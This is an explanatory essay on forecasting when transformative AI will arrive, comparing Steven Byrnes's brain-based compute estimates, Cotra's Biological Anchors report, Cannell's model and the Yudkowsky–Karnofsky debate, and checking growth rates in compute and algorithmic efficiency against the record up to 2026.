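In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a high-end gaming computer from January 2023 would be enough to run an AGI at human speed, where the AGI is as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes the computer has an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

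Byrnes starts from the mechanistic method and lowers its inputs. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because the higher count seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and a calculation that rounded several quantities up. He thinks one signal every ten seconds is a better average than one a second. One FLOP per signal also seems enough to him, because one account of how neurons combine their inputs reduces the process to a series of ANDs and ORs. He arrives at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at most, the same figure Moravec reached in the 1990s.

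Byrnes considers this a generous upper bound, because programmers who understood the brain's methods would not need to simulate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He would therefore divide the estimate by perhaps another 100, though he admits he has no justification for that number. That would leave 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s.

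He later added an example from video games. A nearly perfect emulator of the Super Nintendo console had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, while 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s had run the same games with small errors. The ratio between those clock speeds, 120, is close to his guess of 100. But the original console ran at about 3 megahertz, so even the rough imitation needed a faster machine than the original. The example shows that exact copying takes much more computation than rough copying, but it gives little reason to expect AGI to need less computation than the brain.

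Chess is evidence that far less compute than a brain uses can be enough. Paul Christiano observed that a program can beat any human player with far less computation than an insect's brain performs. Byrnes checked the sizes and found that strong chess networks have fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Doing science may or may not take similarly little computation.

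Many people expect much higher figures. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 forecasters gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for human-level AGI five years after its first demonstration. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects biological comparisons as a guide to dates, would not be surprised if people could eventually run AGI on a home computer from 1995.

Byrnes's estimate applies three years after the method becomes widely known, once programmers have had time to make it efficient. A forecast date depends on the first system that works, which could need much more compute. Byrnes thinks that if his estimate is off by a factor of a thousand, the most likely reason is that researchers miss one of the brain's principles and make up for it with scale.

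### How much an adult brain stores

A graphics card also has to hold the model and read it quickly. If an AGI needed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, an RTX 4090 would take 100 seconds to read the whole model once. Byrnes's argument therefore holds only if the brain stores much less information than its synapse count suggests.

He estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. He reasoned that GPT-3 could probably be compressed to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it would still know about 100 times more than any person about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's knowledge of these subjects would then fit in one gigabyte. If that knowledge occupies roughly 10% of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. Recording 100 bits a second for 25 years gives the same total.

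On this estimate, each synapse stores about a thousandth of a bit. Byrnes gives two reasons for this inefficiency. The visual cortex has to learn edge detection separately in hundreds of thousands of places, while an artificial network can learn it once and reuse it everywhere. Synapses also do calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

In 2024 Byrnes raised the upper limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He left his probabilities unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of that size. At the new limit, though, the model would no longer fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory and would need several cards.

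Byrnes also conceded that he had confused how much a brain knows with how much it could store. Spare capacity seems to help learning, perhaps because a learner has to keep track of many tentative guesses before it knows which are right. Machine-learning researchers get better results by training a large network and compressing it than by training a small one. Training could therefore need much more memory than running the finished system. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, thought that the memory needed to train an AGI would require about 1,000 graphics cards. Byrnes lowered his headline probabilities slightly after reading Cannell's comments.

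### One lifetime as the training run

Byrnes compares the genome to a machine-learning program's source code, a person's life to the training run, and evolution to the work of the researchers who write and improve the code. Nobody counts those researchers' thinking as training compute, so he sees no reason to count evolution either.

The training compute is then the brain's speed multiplied by the length of a childhood and early adulthood:

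10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²³ FLOP.

That is a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and twelve orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's distribution.

Speed accounts for only two of the twelve orders of magnitude in that difference, because Cotra's transformative model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second rather than 10¹⁴. The other ten come from the amount of experience. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a training run of 10³⁵ FLOP lasts 10¹⁹ subjective seconds, or about 300 billion years, compared with 32 years for a person. Someone could accept everything Byrnes says about gaming computers and still expect an enormous training run, because putting 10¹⁴ FLOP/s into Cotra's formula, with proportionally fewer parameters, lowers the requirement by only 3.6 orders of magnitude.

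Byrnes makes the same point by comparing the computation needed for training with the computation used in a year of work. A person who becomes a competent engineer at 20 has by then used about 20 times as much brain computation as she will use in a year of work. Karnofsky had suggested that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year, a ratio about seven orders of magnitude higher than the human one. Cotra's central figures imply a ratio of about 300 billion, which is about ten orders of magnitude higher than the human one.

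Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference except that the algorithms are different. Carl Shulman has suggested that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but evolution could not produce this because people die of other causes first. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it is the main reason. He points out that people's skills tend to level off, which is hard to explain if they are still near the start of an ideal training run.

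Humans are proof that some system can reach human ability with one lifetime of experience. Most of the objections concern the separate question of whether researchers can build another such system.

### Why nobody has built one

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because companies could already have paid for that much compute. If a training run costing between $30 million and $1 billion could produce a transformative model, investors had overlooked an opportunity worth hundreds of trillions of dollars a year. World economic growth would also jump straight from about 3% a year to 30%, whereas technologies usually improve more gradually. Cotra would have expected AI to be earning much more by 2020 if this anchor were right, though she did not think that markets are always efficient or progress always smooth.

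Byrnes answered her in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). He assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from deep neural networks, that people can understand it, and that nobody does yet but somebody eventually will. He did not fully believe these assumptions but wanted to see what followed from them. If they hold, the market argument fails, because no company can invest in running an algorithm that nobody has found.

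This is a good answer to the claim that someone would already have trained the model, but it is less convincing about investment in general. Companies can pay people to look for an unknown algorithm, and one that valuable should attract a lot of money. Still, investors may have doubted that the algorithm existed or that they could keep it to themselves, so a small search effort is only weak evidence against Byrnes.

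Byrnes also objected to the factor of 1,000 by which Cotra raised the lifetime estimate to allow for human engineering being worse than nature's. He considers this double-counting, because Carlsmith's estimate already expresses the brain's work in computer operations. In his electricity example, a computer that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule draws 200 kilowatts, which is 10,000 times what a brain uses. He argues that it would make no sense to multiply that figure by 1,000, to 200 megawatts, on the grounds that human technology is generally less efficient than nature's.

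He is right if researchers have the brain's algorithm. But Carlsmith's figure assumes the right software, whereas Cotra's adjustment mostly allows for researchers having something worse. Cotra estimated how much compute would be enough for people with two to five years to work on the problem, starting from the methods of 2020, while Carlsmith estimated how much would be enough after a discovery that could take much longer.

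### Data and what babies are born with

Existing models need far more experience than people do, but Cotra saw two ways the lifetime anchor could be right, both of which she thought unlikely. A much smaller model, running on 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, might learn from data points lasting 1 to 10 seconds. Or a large model might learn from far less data than expected from the trends for neural networks.

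Training the small model would take about the right amount of compute, roughly 10²³ FLOP, if it has 10¹¹ parameters and one-second data points and K and α take the values in Cotra's worked example. Dividing Byrnes's estimate by his factor of 100 also gives the model's speed. Cotra objected that such a model would have to be much more efficient than the brain, which she did not expect human designers to achieve.

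Byrnes relies on neither possibility. He expects a brain-like algorithm to learn from about as much data as a brain does, and sees no reason for it to follow trends measured on neural networks.

A reader of his 2023 essay thought that neural networks were already closer to the brain than the amount of data they need suggests. The brain's language areas perform perhaps 10²² FLOP in a lifetime, about a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3, while learning from almost a thousand times less text. The reader's explanation was that larger networks learn more from each example. Brains can have many synapses but have little time to learn, so evolution favoured large networks that learn from little data. Developers have plenty of text but limited memory on their chips, so they train smaller networks on more data. If this is right, most of the gap in data comes from trading network size against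 data, and the gap in compute is only one or two orders of magnitude. However, the comparison covers only language, and GPT-3 could not do everything that people do with language.

Babies also start with whatever evolution has built in. On one view, evolution produced the brain's design through something like training on millions of lifetimes, and a program without that design would need much of the same training. Byrnes mostly rejects this. He accepts that the brain's layout and settings are finely tuned, but expects that a small team of programmers could find good enough ones by trial and error.

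The genome's small size limits how much could be built into the brain, but even a short program can take a very long search to find. Cotra's evolution anchor is meant to measure that search. If researchers can find the design by thinking and running small experiments, the right quantity to count is the compute a brain uses in one lifetime. If they have to search for it with computers, as evolution did with animals, the requirement could be many orders of magnitude higher.

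### Sparse signals and dense hardware

Another objection is that graphics cards are inefficient at computation as sparse as the brain's. Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and each connection is inactive most of the time. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, and multiplying by zero takes it as long as multiplying by any other number.

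One reader estimated that a dense simulation would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's upper bound, because it would have to include about 10¹⁵ possible connections, most of them zero, and update them 100 times a second. The card would also be idle most of the time while data loads from memory, so running a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 100 cards.

Another reader multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates a second to get 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At one byte per connection, the model would need 68 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about 850 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each.

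Both readers assume that a program needs about one simulated connection for each real one, which Byrnes denies. He also doubts that the brain uses its computation much better than existing models do. He compared GPT-3 with the tenth of the cortex that does similar work, counting 0.3 seconds of brain activity as one thought. He estimated that the brain uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP for this and that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 use a tenth of that. By Epoch AI's rule of six FLOP per parameter for each token, the two passes take about 10¹² FLOP, so GPT-3's advantage is closer to threefold than tenfold. That advantage also depends on whether processing one token is worth as much as a human thought.

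The dispute matters less for the forecast than it seems. A lifetime at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. The hardware objection rules out a single gaming computer, but the largest developers already have more than enough compute for the training run.

### Cannell's model

Cannell also counts one lifetime of computation, but he does not think that a secret algorithm is missing. In 2022 he proposed that the ability of a well-designed brain or neural network depends mainly on its total training compute:

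P = C × T,

where C is the computation in each step of learning and T is the number of steps. He put brains and artificial systems on a single scale:

| System | Lifetime or training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

His figure for humans is 100 times higher than the one implied by Byrnes's upper bound, because he converts the brain's sparse signals into the dense operations that chips perform. He expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032 and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He thought some new algorithms might be necessary, but that researchers have plenty of ideas and mainly lack the compute to test them.

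The ranking is easier to accept for brains than for machines, because artificial systems do such different things that it is hard to say which animal each one resembles. Cannell compared VPT, an OpenAI system that plays Minecraft, to a cat. He also said at first that VPT played as well as trained people, but withdrew that claim after a reader challenged it.

Training runs have since passed Cannell's figure for human-level compute. GPT-4 used twice that amount in 2023, and Grok 4 used 50 times that amount in 2025. His argument allows for this, because he thought enough compute was necessary but not sufficient for AGI. He expected a project just above the human level to have only a small chance of producing AGI, and projects several orders of magnitude above it to have a larger chance. His forecast extends to 2032, but each larger training run that falls short of AGI makes it less likely that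 compute is the main thing missing.

### When compute is no longer the constraint

Suppose that 10²³ FLOP is enough. If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, lowering the requirement from 10³⁵ to 10²³ FLOP moves the forecast from 2031 to late 2019. With 3.6-fold growth, the date is also in 2019. TAI did not arrive then, although developers already had the compute, so we can no longer use the calculation to predict when they will succeed.

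The date is instead the later of two years:

date = max(year compute is affordable, D + L),

where D is the year in which someone finds the algorithm and L is the number of years needed to develop it and train a model. If compute became affordable in 2019, only D and L matter. A slowdown in chip production in 2030 would make no direct difference, and neither would another tenfold cut in the requirement.

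Byrnes tried to estimate L. He guessed that turning rough research code into reliable large-scale tools would take three to six years. Deep learning took seven years to get from AlexNet to GPT-2, but a new kind of algorithm could reuse much of the money, hardware and expertise that now exist. Training might add less than five years. DeepMind trained AlphaStar with 10²³ FLOP in 14 days, and at that speed a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days and give the model about 30 years of experience.

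That assumes the work can be divided among many chips as easily as AlphaStar's was. A 2015 comparison suggested that the supercomputers of the time could not quite simulate a brain in real time, because their processors could not exchange signals fast enough. Byrnes calculated that most of the brain's connections are short enough to stay within one chip, which would cut the traffic between chips about a thousandfold. He thought there was at least a 25% chance that the whole process would take less than ten years and that the training itself would cost less than $10 million.

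He did not estimate D, and there is hardly any data to estimate it from. A constant yearly chance of discovery shows how much depends on it:

| Chance of discovery each year | Chance within ten years (arithmetic) | Median wait for the discovery (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 34 years |
| 5% | 40% | 14 years |
| 10% | 65% | 7 years |

The brain's FLOP/s and synapse count don't help anyone choose between these rows. More compute could raise the yearly chance by letting researchers try more ideas, but the effect depends on how large the experiments have to be. Byrnes notes that people experiment far more on small clusters than on the largest ones, so a start-up or a university group might well make the discovery. He returned to brain-like AI in June 2025 with *Foom & Doom 1*. Its subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", refers to the idea of a small group building such a system on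 modest hardware.

A thousand RTX 4090 cards could perform 10²³ FLOP in about two weeks at full speed, or in a month and a half at the 30% utilization that Epoch AI assumes for real training runs. Tracking the size of the largest training runs would give no warning of such a project.

In the equation E(t) = C(t) × A(t), the discovery would appear as a jump of up to twelve orders of magnitude in A(t), a gain that ordinary algorithmic progress, at the usual threefold improvement a year, would take 25 years to reach. Cotra's low weight on the lifetime anchor is compatible with such a jump, because her estimate starts from the methods of 2020. A forecaster who accepts her distribution can still add a separate chance that someone finds a method that needs far less compute. For example, if there is a 30% chance that such a method exists, and a 5% chance each year of finding it if it does, the chance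 of discovery within ten years is 12%, however fast compute grows.

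## Arguments from better algorithms, and the record since 2020

A single discovery could cut the compute requirement by many orders of magnitude, which would make an estimate based on 2020 algorithms useless. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected such discoveries and thought nobody could predict their timing. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, he dismissed Bio Anchors as the latest use of a method that had never worked. Six years of new models now make it possible to check parts of his argument and of Cotra's.

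### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available compute, but they have no such graph for knowledge and almost no idea how knowledge changes the compute requirement. In the 1980s Moravec predicted when a supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second, which was then his estimate for the brain. He was nearly right about the date, but the supercomputer that reached that speed in 2008 did not lead to AGI that year.

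He argues that biology can't fill the gap because brains and AI systems use computation too differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. People can see that this would be a mistake because they know roughly how brains and chips use power. If they knew as much about how each uses computation, they would find comparing the two on computation just as unhelpful.

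One difference is that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel many things that a chip could do one after another. A fast sequential machine can simulate a parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. Yudkowsky also estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. He is therefore confident that an AGI could use less computation than a brain, but his argument does not establish when anyone will know how to build one.

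Researchers rarely forget what they have learned, so the compute needed for the most efficient known route to AGI tends to fall. In about 2006 Yudkowsky came across an estimate that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. Someone who knew no better method than repeating evolution might need that many. He reckoned that gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, had lowered the figure by about ten orders of magnitude. He expected further changes of this kind well before 2050.

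He also applied Cotra's assumption about algorithms to the past. She assumed that the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. By his calculation, this would make 2021 methods only about 50 times more efficient than 2006 methods, so 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 system with about 50 times its compute. Matching GPT-2 without transformers or anything else invented after 2017 should have taken only about twice the compute.

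Yudkowsky found this absurd. In 2006 researchers could hardly train networks more than a few layers deep, however much compute they had. The winning entry for the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the output of 107 models. Researchers then had no standard way to get a better result by putting the same effort into one large model.

This is his best argument. If an old method stops improving with more compute, no amount of compute will make it match a newer one, and there may be no finite amount that is enough with 2020 algorithms. A defender of Bio Anchors can answer that researchers have tended to replace each method before it stopped improving, so progress at the frontier stays smooth even though no single method could have sustained it. That answer makes the forecast depend on researchers continuing to find replacements on time.

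Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If so, Cotra's compute requirement might be too low, which would count against his view that her dates were too late. He has the imaginary Open Philanthropy raise this objection and concedes that it is partly fair. His revised position is that biological estimates provide very little information about the date, and that he separately expects AGI sooner than Cotra did.

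### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that Cotra had estimated when one brute-force route to TAI would become affordable, without assuming that TAI would come from the methods of 2020. Her estimate is a soft upper bound on when TAI will arrive, and it fails if the brute-force route does not work at all. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design probably would work, given decades of further ideas.

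Cotra thought the calculation overstated the chance of TAI for years as close as 2025, since developers with enough compute might still lack data, testing or regulatory approval. She thought it understated the chance for 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then. She treated the result as a rough central estimate and admitted to weighing many considerations in her head.

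Yudkowsky was wrong to suggest that Bio Anchors leaves out new methods. But a soft upper bound is less useful than a median, because it gives a date by which TAI is likely but little information about how much sooner it could come. To read the same date as a median, a forecaster has to believe that possible delays and shortcuts roughly cancel, and nobody has measured either.

Karnofsky also responded to the comparison with watts, saying he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI systematically improved as it used more power, systems had begun to show insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power, and nobody had a better measure. He thought computation came much closer to meeting those conditions. He also saw good reason to think that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, which makes evolution's total relevant as an upper limit even if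 it is a poor median estimate.

One reader objected that evolution and human research search for solutions so differently that the compute used by one is little guide to the compute needed by the other. Karnofsky replied that the two don't need to be similar for him to guess that people will need no more compute than evolution did. That is a reasonable argument for an upper limit, but it doesn't help in choosing an estimate between 10²³ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, the range where most of the disagreement about dates lies.

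Karnofsky put more trust in conclusions that need fewer assumptions. He wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that at the growth rates in Bio Anchors, even the long-horizon and evolution requirements would probably become affordable this century.

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's 2020 report because its median of 2050 fit Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that the report had left him with a median forty years away, while several people he knew had read it and arrived at fifteen years or less. A reader fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it predicted more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020, but got a median of 25 years after dropping every prediction later than 2100. The pattern is loose, and it can't show which of Cotra's inputs was wrong.

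Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about how soon a new approach would replace deep learning. Yudkowsky expected that if AGI came as late as 2040, it would come from a method nobody yet knew. Karnofsky pointed out that deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and that the field may have changed direction more often before 2012 because it was making less progress.

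So far Karnofsky has been closer to the truth on this point. Astral Codex Ten finds no new paradigm by 2026, and only two changes in the long-run trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, when developers started having models do much more computation while answering.

Yudkowsky's suspicion about the GPT design has held up poorly, since models have improved far beyond GPT-3. But developers have also changed how they train models, so the improvement is not a clean test of the design. His example of a possible smaller advance was mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input. He did not expect it to succeed, but many leading models now use it, and it has become part of ordinary algorithmic progress.

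Yudkowsky also argued that either deep learning would pay off before 2050 or its slow progress would push researchers to find something better. According to Astral Codex Ten, this has turned out basically right, with deep learning paying off first. That verdict is a little early, since TAI has not arrived.

### Does the result depend on a few growth inputs?

The blogger nostalgebraist attacked a different part of Bio Anchors. He argued that the elaborate anchors concealed a simple assumption that Moore's law would continue, meaning here that the price of computing would keep falling. He tried other price assumptions in Cotra's spreadsheet:

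| Improvement in compute per dollar | Chance of TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 864-fold | 52% |
| 86,400-fold | 66% |
| 8.6-million-fold | 78% |

These results are what the model should produce, though some readers thought they were nonsensical. Each tenfold improvement adds six or seven percentage points, which is about right for a distribution that covers 22 orders of magnitude and peaks in the middle. The first row is above zero because spending still grows and algorithms still improve when hardware gets no cheaper. So hardware prices matter a good deal for the chance of TAI by 2100, but the result does not depend on Moore's law alone.

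*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that Cotra assumed the price of compute would fall too fast. She had it halving about every 2.5 years for 50 years, and those twenty halvings would make compute about a million times cheaper. Slower progress in hardware would have made her dates later.

Nostalgebraist added in passing that readers should also doubt Cotra's forecast for algorithms. She had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and she relied mostly on one paper about image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Nostalgebraist was right about the type of weakness but focused on the wrong input. Hobbhahn, writing two years after Cotra, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected.

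### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers choose a level of performance and compare the compute that an old method and a new one need to reach it. If the old method takes C₁ FLOP and a method invented n years later takes C₂, the yearly gain is

(C₁ ÷ C₂)^(1/n).

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain over seven years works out at 1.7-fold a year.

Cotra had a little other evidence. Hernandez and Brown also reported that, on fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. A 2013 survey by Katja Grace covered six fields, and Christiano told Cotra that its results suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a slower pace than most of this evidence implied because she reasoned that large groups of researchers can directly optimise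 for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative task that no model had yet performed. She thought progress on such a task might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

Her reasons were sensible, but the adjustment went the wrong way. It lowered the yearly gain from about 1.7-fold to 1.3-fold, while Epoch AI's estimate is about threefold. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the error. The rest comes from her starting point, the gain measured on image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to the difficulty of the task, which can change the measured pace by an order of magnitude. Matching AlexNet was easy, so researchers had already found many of the savings, whereas tasks at the frontier of AI still left a lot of room for improvement.

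Epoch AI's threefold figure dates from 2024. Its researchers collected more than 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023, and used a statistical model to separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range means yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

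### Counting the same gain twice

A forecaster can account for better algorithms by raising the effective compute available or by lowering the requirement, but not both. Suppose TAI takes 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and algorithms have improved threefold a year for six years, a 729-fold gain. The requirement with 2026 algorithms is then about 1.4 × 10³² FLOP.

The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 5.4 orders of magnitude below the lower requirement. Converted to 2020 terms, that run used 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is also 5.4 orders below the original 10³⁵. But comparing the lower requirement with the higher effective compute gives a gap of only 2.6 orders, which at 10.7-fold annual growth makes the forecast date almost three years too early.

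The mistake is harder to spot when the requirement comes from an argument about new methods. The trend that Epoch AI measured already includes the effect of the transformer, which appeared in 2017. A forecast therefore counts the same kind of progress twice if it puts the requirement for TAI far below 10³⁵ FLOP on the grounds that researchers will surely invent something as important as the transformer, and then applies the usual growth rate. Only a discovery larger than the trend implies, such as the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes imagines, justifies a further reduction.

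### How far the estimates disagree

Newer studies have made the pace of algorithmic progress look less certain. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published estimates that the compute needed to match an older model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

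The table below applies each rate for six years to a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Gain over six years (arithmetic) | Effective compute in 2020 terms, FLOP (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 assumption | 1.3× | 5× | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7× | 26× | 10²⁸ |
| Epoch AI, language models | 3× | 730× | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 47,000× | 2 × 10³¹ |
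| MIRI, low | 16× | 17 million× | 8 × 10³³ |
| MIRI, high | 60× | 47 billion× | 2 × 10³⁷ |

The results differ by ten orders of magnitude, nearly as much as Cotra's anchors. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore applies to the present as well as the future, because nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how much effective compute developers already have.

MIRI's higher figure can't apply to the frontier unless TAI requires an extremely large amount of compute, because it would mean that developers had passed the middle of Cotra's distribution long ago. The figure more likely reflects that matching an existing model is easier than being the first to reach that level. A developer trying to match last year's best model knows the result is possible, can copy methods that worked, and can train a small model on the output of a larger one. These advantages don't necessarily make the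 next record-breaking run more efficient.

Catching up can't be the whole explanation, however. Hernandez and Brown also measured how much compute later methods needed to match an old result, AlexNet's 2012 performance, and they found one of the slowest rates in the table. Researchers had been improving on that result for years. The compute needed for an ability probably falls fastest soon after the ability first appears, so the rate depends on which ability a researcher picks and how long ago a model first had it.

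A forecast of TAI depends on the rate at which better algorithms help the largest runs reach new abilities. Epoch AI's figure of threefold a year is the most reasonable choice, because it comes from many language models over more than a decade. It could still be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which compounds to a factor of 64 over six years.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) questioned whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. Earlier work had put the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature added a further gain of less than tenfold, so the total was under 100-fold.

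They then compared older and newer designs at several sizes. Most innovations gave about the same advantage at every size, but the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with compute. By extrapolating that difference to larger runs, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. One of Davidson's reviewers had already objected to multiplying software gains by hardware gains, because the software gains can depend on the amount of compute.

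A 100-fold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year, so Cotra's pessimistic assumption was fairly close for someone training small models. The threefold rate applies to developers who greatly increased their compute over the same period.

This finding also supports Yudkowsky's historical test of Cotra's assumption. Matching GPT-2 without transformers would probably take much more than twice the compute, and the multiple would be even higher for a larger model.

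The gain A(t) in the equation for effective compute would then depend on C as well as on the year. If training compute stops growing around 2030, measured algorithmic progress could slow too, because developers would no longer get the extra gains that come with larger training runs. Forecasts in which algorithms keep improving threefold a year while compute stalls would be too optimistic.

The starting year also matters, because the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, the transformer, came before 2020 and was already in GPT-3. A forecaster who applies the 2012–2023 trend to the years after GPT-3 assumes that later discoveries have been about as valuable. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence. Without it, an estimate of the compute needed to match a 2026 training run using 2020 algorithms could be one or two orders of magnitude too high.

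### The 2020 forecast against the record

Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. It is too early to judge those probabilities by the outcome, but the growth rates behind them are easier to check.

Astral Codex Ten compares her expectation of 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute with a measured rate of 10.7-fold, which is three times as high. Algorithms improved 3.0-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold, which accounts for a factor of 2.3. Faster growth in physical compute accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, about 77% of the error is in algorithms and 23% in physical compute.

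Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close, which is impressive because she made them before the boom in data centres. She did not allow for developers running their largest training jobs for longer, which probably explains much of the error in her forecast of physical compute.

The measured growth rate for physical compute, 3.6-fold a year, is an approximate trend. The largest known training run grew about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025. If no run has exceeded Grok 4 since then, the average from May 2020 to September 2026 falls to 3.2-fold.

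If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it reaches about 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches about 10³⁰. Developers would not have reached 10³⁰ until 2032 at the slower rate, so they are more than five years ahead of it.

Effective compute has therefore reached roughly the level at which Cotra's cumulative chance of TAI was 10%. This is only approximate, because she expected spending to grow quickly at first and slowly later, rather than at a constant rate.

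### Did Davidson expect 3.6-fold or 2.5-fold growth?

Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6-fold as Davidson's expectation too, but the default settings of his interactive Takeoff Speeds model produce about 2.5-fold. That increase comes mainly from spending and software. The economy there grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of chips used for training grows 55%, for a combined factor of 1.9. Software improves by a factor of about 1.25, which brings the total to roughly 2.4, and slow hardware improvement accounts for the rest.

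The ratio of 3.6 to 2.5 is 1.44, close to Epoch AI's estimate of how much more computation a dollar buys each year. So the higher figure probably includes a normal improvement in hardware prices that the interactive model's early years mostly leave out. Davidson's modeled growth rate also changes over time. Without automation, it falls from about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (5-fold) to 0.4 (2.5-fold). If the two periods last equally long, the average is 3.5-fold.

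The 3.6 could also be a copying error, since it matches the measured growth in physical compute. Which figure is right hardly affects the conclusion about algorithms. If Davidson expected 2.5-fold growth, algorithms still account for about 60% of his error.

### Requirements that now look too low

Effective compute of about 10³⁰ FLOP has not produced TAI. The direct estimate from the largest known run, 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is close to the figure from the trend. So a requirement well below 10³⁰ FLOP looks unlikely for anything resembling current methods.

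How unlikely a low compute requirement now looks depends on how the requirement is defined. Cotra's definition gave researchers two to five years to work out how to use the compute. By late 2026, they had had about 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute for five years and about 10²⁸ FLOP for two. The evidence against requirements below 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore strong, and it weakens gradually as the requirement approaches 10³⁰.

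Developers may also have already trained a transformative model without anyone knowing it. Cotra defines such a model by what its running copies would do to the world, and companies need time to put new software to use. This possibility matters mostly for requirements close to 10³⁰, since models trained with much less compute have been in use for years.

About a tenth of Cotra's distribution lies below 10³⁰ FLOP. If a forecaster removes that tenth and scales up the rest, the new median is the old 55th percentile. This raises the median requirement by about one order of magnitude, which delays the date by about a year at 10.7-fold annual growth. The absence of TAI so far is therefore a modest reason to forecast later dates, much weaker than the reason faster growth gives to forecast earlier ones.

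Repeating the harsher cut that Cotra made in 2020 would now remove everything below 10³⁰ and trim requirements up to 10³⁴. But she trimmed the higher figures partly because AI had earned so little by 2020, and that reason is much weaker now that companies are making large sums from AI.

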